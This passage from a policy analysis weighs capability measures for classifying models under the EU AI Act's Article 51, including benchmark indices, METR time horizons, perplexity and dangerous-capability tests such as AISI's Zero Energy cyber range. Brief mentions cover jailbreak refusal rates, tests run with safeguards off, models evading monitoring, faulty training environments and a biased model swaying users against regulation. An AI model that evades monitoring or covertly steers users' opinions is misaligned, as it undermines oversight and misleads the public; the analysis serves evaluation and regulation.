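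The estimates are too imprecise for a narrow margin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as about five months of progress. The interval extends further above the score than below it, probably because the model scored near the maximum on many tests, and those tests give little evidence of how much better it is.

New results can also change old scores, which is a problem for a legal threshold. When Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks and fits the formula again, it revises its estimates of how difficult existing benchmarks are and how capable existing models are, including models that nobody has retested. A model could therefore cross the threshold in either direction because of someone else's results. The Commission could avoid this by freezing the values for a set period, which it would have to do anyway for any formula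 that providers need to apply themselves.

A high rank on the index also doesn't guarantee good work. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. This matters little for identifying high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines them by comparison with other models. It would matter more if the Commission used the score to measure what a model can do for a business or an attacker.

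### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50 percent time horizon", which is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Because the horizon measures human time, a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in minutes, or fail at it.

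Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR first times people on each task, then runs each model about eight times on the same tasks. Finally it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the formula gives an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 16-hour task. The same model therefore has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both.

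A regulator would have to choose between the 50 percent and 80 percent figures. The 80 percent figure is the better guide to usefulness, because a company that wants to delegate work needs a model that rarely fails. But an attacker who can try the same thing 20 times may accept a success rate well below 50 percent.

The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR then estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, according to an Anthropic text that 53AI republished.

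The trend has also steepened. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

The uncertainty is greatest for the best models. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them, and that the models could already do almost all of the suite's tasks. At tenfold growth a year, this interval covers about 13 months of progress. If the legal threshold were eight hours, nobody could say with confidence whether Opus 4.6 exceeded it.

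Errors in the human times add to this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions:

- The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent.
- A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a true 12 hours could appear as anything from 5 to 28.
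- Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

The stable doubling time suggests that such errors tend to affect all the models' scores similarly. They would therefore distort a threshold fixed in hours more than one that compares each model with the leading model.

Even comparing models by time horizon needs care, because multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule such as "half the leader's horizon" would be stricter in some parts of the scale than in others.

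The measure is also narrower than the Act's definition. The original tasks were all in software engineering or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly by type of task. A model that is excellent at programming and weak elsewhere would get a long horizon. That result may be useful to someone worried about cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that the model is among the most capable in general.

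Adding longer tasks would restore some precision, but it can break the link with older results. When METR (2026) moved to its current suite, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had estimated before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some needed too many changes to the software that runs them. A regulator that tied its threshold to a reference model might later be unable to retest that model.

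Lawyers and legislators would find an hour of skilled work easier to understand than an index point or a floating-point operation. But the Act sets its threshold at the frontier, where this scale is least reliable.

### The Joint Research Centre's framework for generality

The third scale starts from human psychology. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, want to turn the phrase "significant generality" in the Act's definition into something measurable. They take a list of 14 cognitive abilities, adapted from a standard theory of human intelligence, and select four areas:

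- attention and search: picking out relevant information
- comprehension and expression: understanding and producing language or other meaningful content
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples or instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They accept that others might defend a different selection. Planning and acting in sequence is on the longer list but not among the four. This is a serious omission now that so many models work as agents.

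Burden and colleagues reject plain averages of benchmark scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many points a model can get by guessing. They disagree on this with Hobbhahn and colleagues, whose study is in the same series. Burden and colleagues instead look at individual questions, using ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to grade how much each question demands of each ability, and human reviewers have validated its grades.

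To score a model on reasoning, the evaluator groups the questions by the level of reasoning they demand and discards any that demand a higher level of another ability, so that a failure at reading doesn't count as a failure at reasoning. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model that correctly answers 60 percent of level 4 questions and 40 percent of level 5 questions would score about 4.5.

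These scores also predict how a model will do on unfamiliar questions. If the model will answer one question correctly and another incorrectly, the predictions typically rank the two in the right order at least 85 percent of the time. This is evidence that the levels describe real demands.

A regulator then has to combine the scores from the four areas. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a model scores 5 in three areas and 2 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 4.25, which is above the threshold. Its geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) is 3.98, and its harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, is 3.64, so both are below the threshold. The model would meet a rule that required at least 4 in any three areas, but not one that required it in all four.

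The choice of average made little difference for real models, because most had fairly even abilities, but the choice of cut-off made a large difference. Burden and colleagues tested cut-offs between 3.0 and 4.5 on 15 models, six of which are shown in the table. They did not recommend any of these cut-offs as the legal threshold.

| Model | Average level | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
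|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the 15 models pass a threshold of 3.5, four pass 4.0 and one passes 4.5. Burden and colleagues say that a threshold of 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But by their own averages, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B fall just short of 4.0, while a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs passes with about one twenty-ninth as many parameters as Llama. A threshold of 4.0 is too high for deciding what counts as general-purpose, since almost everyone would put GPT-4o in that category.

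A threshold between o1-mini and o1 would have reasonably picked out the most advanced models in this group. The scores could therefore also help decide which models pose systemic risk, though Burden and colleagues did not design them for that. They say their scale avoids saturation because evaluators can use new questions without changing the levels. This works only if someone can write questions hard enough for the best models and grade the answers consistently.

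The link between the levels and human ability is also weakest at the top of the scale, where the models that matter most under Article 51 would fall. Burden and colleagues propose to calibrate the scale so that one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, one in 1,000 a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 participants, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions and asking experts. The calibration would also depend on who took part, because science graduates would find the same question easier than the general public would.

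The approach was meant to stay relevant for about two years. The Commission has not used it and still identifies general-purpose models by training compute.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't require exam questions. The evaluator gives the model text it hasn't seen before and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

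The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws predict. When perplexity falls from 4 to 2, this loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Perplexity appeals to researchers because developers already track this loss during pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Loss on text has no fixed limit like a benchmark's 100 percent, but it cannot fall forever, because text can never be predicted perfectly. Nobody knows how low it can go. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports OpenAI's warning that near this lower limit, a tiny fall in perplexity could bring a large gain in intelligence.

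A model with lower perplexity is also not always the more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 99 percent on nine questions and one in a million on the tenth. The second gives the correct answer 60 percent on seven questions and 40 percent on three. The first model gets nine right and the second gets seven, yet the first has a perplexity of about 4.0 and the second about 1.9, because perplexity heavily penalizes the first model's one confident mistake.

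Comparing models from different developers is harder still. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* explains that a developer can change the score just by changing the model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it splits text into. A common test would need to use the same texts for every model and correct for token size, for example by measuring loss per character.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

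Perplexity moved from research into policy in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

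A commentary by Downes (2026) quotes the essay's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh if developers do stop until the safeguards exist, but the proposal depends on developers agreeing on where the limits are and when a developer has done enough to cross one.

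Pachocki's figures are for log-perplexity, or loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematical results.

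According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the measurements use computer code that OpenAI kept out of training. Critics object that newer models train on more code, so they may improve faster on this test than in general. Ivanov found little sign of this distortion in models with public parameters, where the results hardly changed between code, web pages and other text.

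A greater weakness is that perplexity barely changed while OpenAI's models improved enormously. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from training after the pretraining stage and from longer reasoning. Perplexity has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3.

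Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit. The clearest is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out in a table.

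| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

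Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the figure worse. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the argument that a change in training methods may raise the loss without making the model any weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable the model was. This objection is stronger against a law than against a voluntary limit, because every provider near a legal limit would have a reason to look for such tricks.

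The third objection is that a limit only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater danger that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another problem from the reply, which is that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways of training. The AI Act's compute threshold has a weaker form of this incentive problem because it also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning.

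Ivanov's analysis gives a rough idea of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of their progress (interval 35 to 75 percent) would have continued under a limit. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit made other methods the only way forward. If it does apply, models at a fixed perplexity limit would gain about as much in two years as the best open-weight models now gain in one.

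Even so, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training. If a more efficient method cuts training compute tenfold and the model predicts text equally well, its perplexity stays the same.

Kaplan also reports in the reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less, and that these include some that advanced the frontier. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025, the presumption would miss most of the 2026 models from one of the leading developers. Kaplan's statement does not show whether any of them fell below the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

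For limits on development, Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the first measures general capability. The other two would be closer to tests for particular dangers.

### Which of them could work in law?

A replacement for training compute would need to keep distinguishing between the best models as they improve, give a result before a model is released, and let someone other than the provider check that result. The four scales have different weaknesses.

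| Scale | As models improve | Before release | Calculation by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Works if evaluators keep adding harder benchmarks | Possible once training ends | Possible for any model they can test |
| METR's time horizon | Already very uncertain for the best models | Possible once training ends | Possible, but needs costly human timings |
| Burden and colleagues' levels | Needs harder questions, and human levels become extrapolations | Possible once training ends | Possible with access to the model and the questions |
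| Perplexity | No fixed ceiling, but misses gains after pretraining | Available after pretraining and predictable earlier | Practical mainly for open-weight models |

The Epoch index comes closest to what the Act's definition requires. It compares models across many kinds of task, remains usable when the tests change, and is precise enough to distinguish the leading models from those a year behind. The Commission would still have to choose its own benchmarks or accept Epoch AI's, and then explain that choice to providers whose models fall just above the threshold.

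Of the four scales, only perplexity could give notice about as early as compute does. A provider can estimate it from small training runs and measure it before the later stages of training begin. But that early figure describes an unfinished model, and according to Kaplan's numbers, two finished models with the same loss can be more than 20 points apart.

How much an outsider can verify depends on their access to the model. To calculate perplexity, an evaluator needs the probability the model assigns to each token of a chosen text. Ivanov could get these probabilities by running open-weight models, but one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was too large for the available machine. For closed models, the evaluator would have to rely on the provider. Companies also use their own test data, so, as oaoage notes, only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. The other three scales need only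 the model's answers, which anyone with ordinary access can collect.

That ordinary access starts only when a model is released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the newest scores well above Fable 5.2. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate those scores from public tests. To get any of the four measures before a model reached the market, the Commission would have to rely on the provider's results or obtain access for its own evaluators.

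## Should models be classified by tests for dangerous abilities?

A general scale shows how a model compares with others overall, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a company's network. Tests for dangerous abilities try to find that out directly. The tester gives the model a task that an attacker would care about, or a harmless stand-in for one, and records how far the model gets.

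Scores on general tests and on tests for dangerous abilities usually rise together. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the view of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. But the scores can diverge. A model that leads in mathematics may score poorly on virology because its developer removed the relevant papers from the training data, and a middling model may be very good at hacking because its developer trained it mostly on code.

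Tests of what a model can do and tests of what it agrees to do can lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more dangerous. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 percent. Astra looks safer based on refusals, but it is far better at hacking when the safeguards are off. Ability is the better basis for classification because the Commission doesn't let a provider leave the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards.

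### Vanschoren's review of safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the six outside studies for the Joint Research Centre, makes the case for using such tests under Article 51. Vanschoren, who also worked on the combined benchmark score, argues that high capability does not always mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Vanschoren therefore wants the authorities to look at "safety benchmarks" as well as general ones.

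The study takes its four risk areas from a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. One of them, harmful manipulation, means distorting people's behaviour in a targeted way, particularly over long conversations, and causing significant harm on a large scale. The state of testing varies widely between the four areas.

| Risk area | State of testing in 2025 | Example | What the example measures |
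|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Quite mature | Meta's CyberSecEval | Hacking skills and how easily others can misuse the model |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Several efforts under way | Work by the research organisation RAND | Biological knowledge |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | OpenAI's MakeMePay | Whether one AI can persuade another to send it money |
| Loss of control | Early | METR's time horizon | Length of the tasks a model can complete on its own |

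The tests in the bottom two rows are less relevant to their risks than they appear. Persuading another AI to give up money is quite different from changing how people behave. Vanschoren also lists tests of whether models repeat common falsehoods or write hateful text, which are even less relevant. For loss of control, the only example is time horizon, a measure of general ability. A regulator can infer from a long time horizon that a model could do a lot of damage if it escaped control, but not whether it would try.

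Vanschoren acknowledges gaps in the existing tests. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a single narrow behaviour, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Researchers have traditionally worked on harmful content such as bias and toxic language, while the Code puts more weight on security and misuse. Developers use their own methods, and there is no common standard. The broadest test in the study is AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail it more than 10 percent of the time. But it measures whether a model resists harmful requests, so it has the same limitation as OpenAI's refusal figures.

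### A cheap screen before the costly tests

Thorough testing is costly, so Vanschoren proposes doing it in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take a fairly cheap set of general benchmarks, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with users. A model that scored below a minimum and showed no warning signs would normally need no further tests. The rest would take targeted tests for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as would any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, whatever its general score.

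Using a general test to decide which models take safety benchmarks is a sensible way to spend a testing budget. But if safety benchmarks are valuable because they catch dangerous models that general tests underrate, a general test is a poor way to choose, since it can exclude those same models. The exception for high-risk fields helps only when the developer or a customer has announced such a use, which a hacker will not do.

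The study is also unclear about whether one kind of result would be enough to classify a model or both would be needed. It calls the scheme a "dual-trigger" framework, which suggests that either would be enough, but it also describes classifying models on "a combination" of the two. If either is enough, a mediocre model with one dangerous skill enters the upper tier, and this is the only reading that adds anything useful to the law. If both are needed, one of the most capable models in the world could stay out of the tier by refusing harmful requests, which would contradict Article 51(1)(a), under which high-impact capabilities are sufficient.

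The Act's relative definition complicates even that reading. One could argue that a model that matches the most advanced models only at hacking has "high-impact capabilities", but recital 111 also refers to the model's generality. Specialised biological models may not count as general-purpose, in which case no test under Article 51 would apply to them.

### The thresholds that developers already use

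The leading developers have tied decisions to dangerous abilities for several years. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy set out capability levels and the protections that each would require, and the company promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. GovAI, a research organisation, says that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including the AI Act. A threshold in one of these frameworks describes what a model would have to be able to do:

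- **Anthropic:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. This is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026.
- **OpenAI:** the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI calls this level "Critical". It rated GPT-5.6 Sol one step lower, at "High".
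- **Google DeepMind:** the model is persuasive enough that someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable expectation. Google DeepMind added this threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

When a model crosses one of these thresholds, its developer must add safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic runs separate programs that screen for dangerous requests, grants exemptions to trusted users, rewards outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and tightens security against theft of the model.

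The Code of Practice applies the same idea in a form the AI Office can supervise. The final version, from July 2025, requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four areas. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and must include at least one that the provider's model has not yet reached. Signatories must also describe the safeguards for each tier and explain how the tiers help them decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because each provider writes its own tiers, the same model could fall into different tiers under two companies' frameworks.

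All of this happens after classification. Article 51 determines whether the extra duties apply to a model, and the Code's tiers and the developers' thresholds then help determine which safeguards it needs. A provider that puts its model in too low a tier still has to keep testing it and reporting incidents, so it may discover the mistake. But if the Commission misses a model under Article 51, the provider has no duty under Article 55 to look for dangerous abilities.

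That makes it hard to use these tests as the main trigger, because whether a provider has to produce the results would depend on the results themselves. The Commission could require every provider of a general-purpose model to run a short test, as Vanschoren suggests, or it could have someone else test models that looked suspicious for other reasons.

### Zero Energy

A test in the UK shows how quickly a dangerous ability can appear. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network is meant to test whether a model can find and use a way in when nobody has planted one.

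The results came out on 1 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

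Twelve runs is a small sample, but enough to show that the success was not luck. A model with a true success rate of 75 percent would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3 percent of the time. The pass rate also doesn't show how the two successful models differed in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out in detail:

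- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public versions will do.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One built-in Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment.
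- A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The test may understate the danger in other respects. According to Zorz, AISI thinks the models could get better results with better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the situation many threat assessments are about.

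So the test does not show that these models could break into any company. The comparison between models is more reliable, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network, because flaws in the set-up that helped all three models can't explain why only two succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the result a sign of rapid advance since April. At that time, Claude Mythos Preview had just become the first model to finish The Last Ones, an earlier simulation of a small and weakly defended network. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

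The change looks more sudden on some tests than on others. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks of varying difficulty, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but gradual improvement. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top grade, "Elite". On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

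Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If an attack takes *n* steps in a row and the model has the same chance *p* of completing each, its chance of completing the whole attack is

chance of success = p^n

If an attack has 32 steps, a model that completes each one 90 percent of the time succeeds overall in about 3 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step the overall success rate is 19 percent, and at 99 percent it is 72 percent. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because a model can go back and try something else, but steady progress on the individual steps can still leave the overall success rate almost unchanged for a long time before it rises sharply.

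A pass-or-fail test of a complete attack therefore gives regulators very little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which gave no hint that its successors would succeed every time. A regulator who watched the graded tests, or counted completed steps, would have seen the ability coming. But regulators can underestimate the pace of progress even with a graded measure. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can do with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Newer models have since outpaced the earlier projections.

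### Where would the pass mark go?

Zero Energy would have been a poor trigger for Article 51, because a rule covering only models that could beat it would have left out GPT-5.6 Sol, whose hacking ability OpenAI already rated as High. The result was still very useful as a guide to safeguards. Constantin reports that AISI found it consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical.

None of the four risk areas has an agreed threshold. Vanschoren proposes none and would leave the choice to an expert group. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It now relies on written arguments that a model is safe, and admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its threshold for automated AI research requires a lot of judgement because no benchmark alone can show whether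 a model meets either of the two conditions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

Companies can tolerate this vagueness because they set the thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A provider facing a fine is entitled to a more definite threshold. Irregular's results show how difficult it would be to set one, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. A pass mark of, say, half the medium tasks depends on medium tasks being reliably easier than hard ones, which they weren't for GPT-5.6 Sol.

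A regulator can use a test without turning it into an automatic rule. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model after weighing the evidence, and a strong result on a dangerous task is good evidence even without an official pass mark. A provider can dispute the test conditions, as anyone could with Zero Energy, and the Commission can take those arguments into account.

Pass marks also go out of date, though this is less of a problem for tests of dangerous abilities than for general benchmarks. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) was already describing models too capable for the available tests to measure. When the leading models all score near the maximum, a test can no longer provide the ranking that the Act's relative definition requires, but it can still show that each model has the ability in question.

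### Missing dangers, secret questions and cost

Classifying models by their dangerous abilities can only cover dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Vanschoren accepts that fixed benchmarks may miss harmful behaviour that nobody foresaw, and recommends adding monitoring after release and red-teaming, in which people search for weaknesses without a fixed list of questions. AISI's experience supports this, because the Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations. A general measure has an advantage here, because if dangerous skills mostly come with general progress, a very capable model deserves attention even before anyone knows which dangerous skill it has acquired. This is a reason to use general ability to classify models and specific tests to find the ones it misses.

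Some of the best test questions are dangerous to publish. A realistic exam on biological weapons reveals which steps matter, and a detailed account of a successful attack can help the next attacker. Yet Hobbhahn and colleagues insisted on public benchmarks so that providers could check their own models. A regulator could publish what a test covers, how it is scored and a few harmless examples, while keeping the questions secret and letting providers examine disputed results in confidence. AILuminate already mixes public and private prompts, partly to stop developers from preparing for the exact questions. But a provider still could not know for certain, before applying to the regulator, whether its model met the threshold.

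Cost is a fairly weak objection to hacking tests. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs come to about $2,000 of model usage, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 to about $4,700. Most of the expense lies in building the network, which a public body has to pay for only once for all the models it tests. Vanschoren recommends shared facilities for the same reason. Tests that need people cost more and take longer, particularly those that compare how well novices do with and without a model's help. A public body also can't buy the access that made AISI's test informative, because only the developer could supply a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off before the public release.

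## Should the number of users or the size of the developer count?

Training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities all describe the model itself. A regulator could instead consider how many people use a model or how big its developer is, neither of which requires testing the model. But popular models and models from big developers are not always the most capable.

### Small flaws, many users

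The argument for counting users is that a chatbot that slants its answers slightly does little harm to any one person, but the effect adds up across many people. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, reports that some AI tools have 800 million weekly users. If a slanted answer changed the opinion of one user in 1,000, a tool with 800 million users would change 800,000 opinions, while a tool with 100,000 users would change 100.

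Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the six outside studies for the Joint Research Centre. They think the risks of reach come mostly from bias, meaning a model's tendency to select or frame information in ways that shape what users believe. A model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. It could sway public debate by arguing against AI regulation whenever someone asked about it. Other models might repeat gender stereotypes in stories, treat American customs as the norm or misinform people about climate change.

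Röttger and colleagues concede that these harms are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities, since reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they consider it almost certain that the harms are already happening, because ordinary use is enough to cause them. They support this with examples but no measurements of how far a chatbot's bias shifts public opinion, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

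Thresholds based on user numbers also leave out models used in critical services such as hospitals, power grids and banks. A model that advises the control rooms of 30 electricity companies might have only a few thousand users, yet a fault in it could affect millions of people who have never used it.

### The user criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model, and two of them concern users. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. That impact is presumed once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure.

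The presumption in point (f) is much weaker than the one for compute. A model with 10,000 business users meets only one criterion, and nothing changes for its provider unless the Commission designates it.

Point (f) also seems to count businesses that registered but never used the model. Because it sets no time period, a model that has since lost most of its customers might still qualify. The criterion could miss some of the most widely used open-weight models, because a business that downloads one and runs it on its own servers may not have registered with anyone.

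It is also uncertain whether reach alone could justify a designation. The annex refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that reach could be enough. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider of a popular but mediocre model could rely on that definition in court. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to use reach and propose it as one criterion among several.

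### A monthly count

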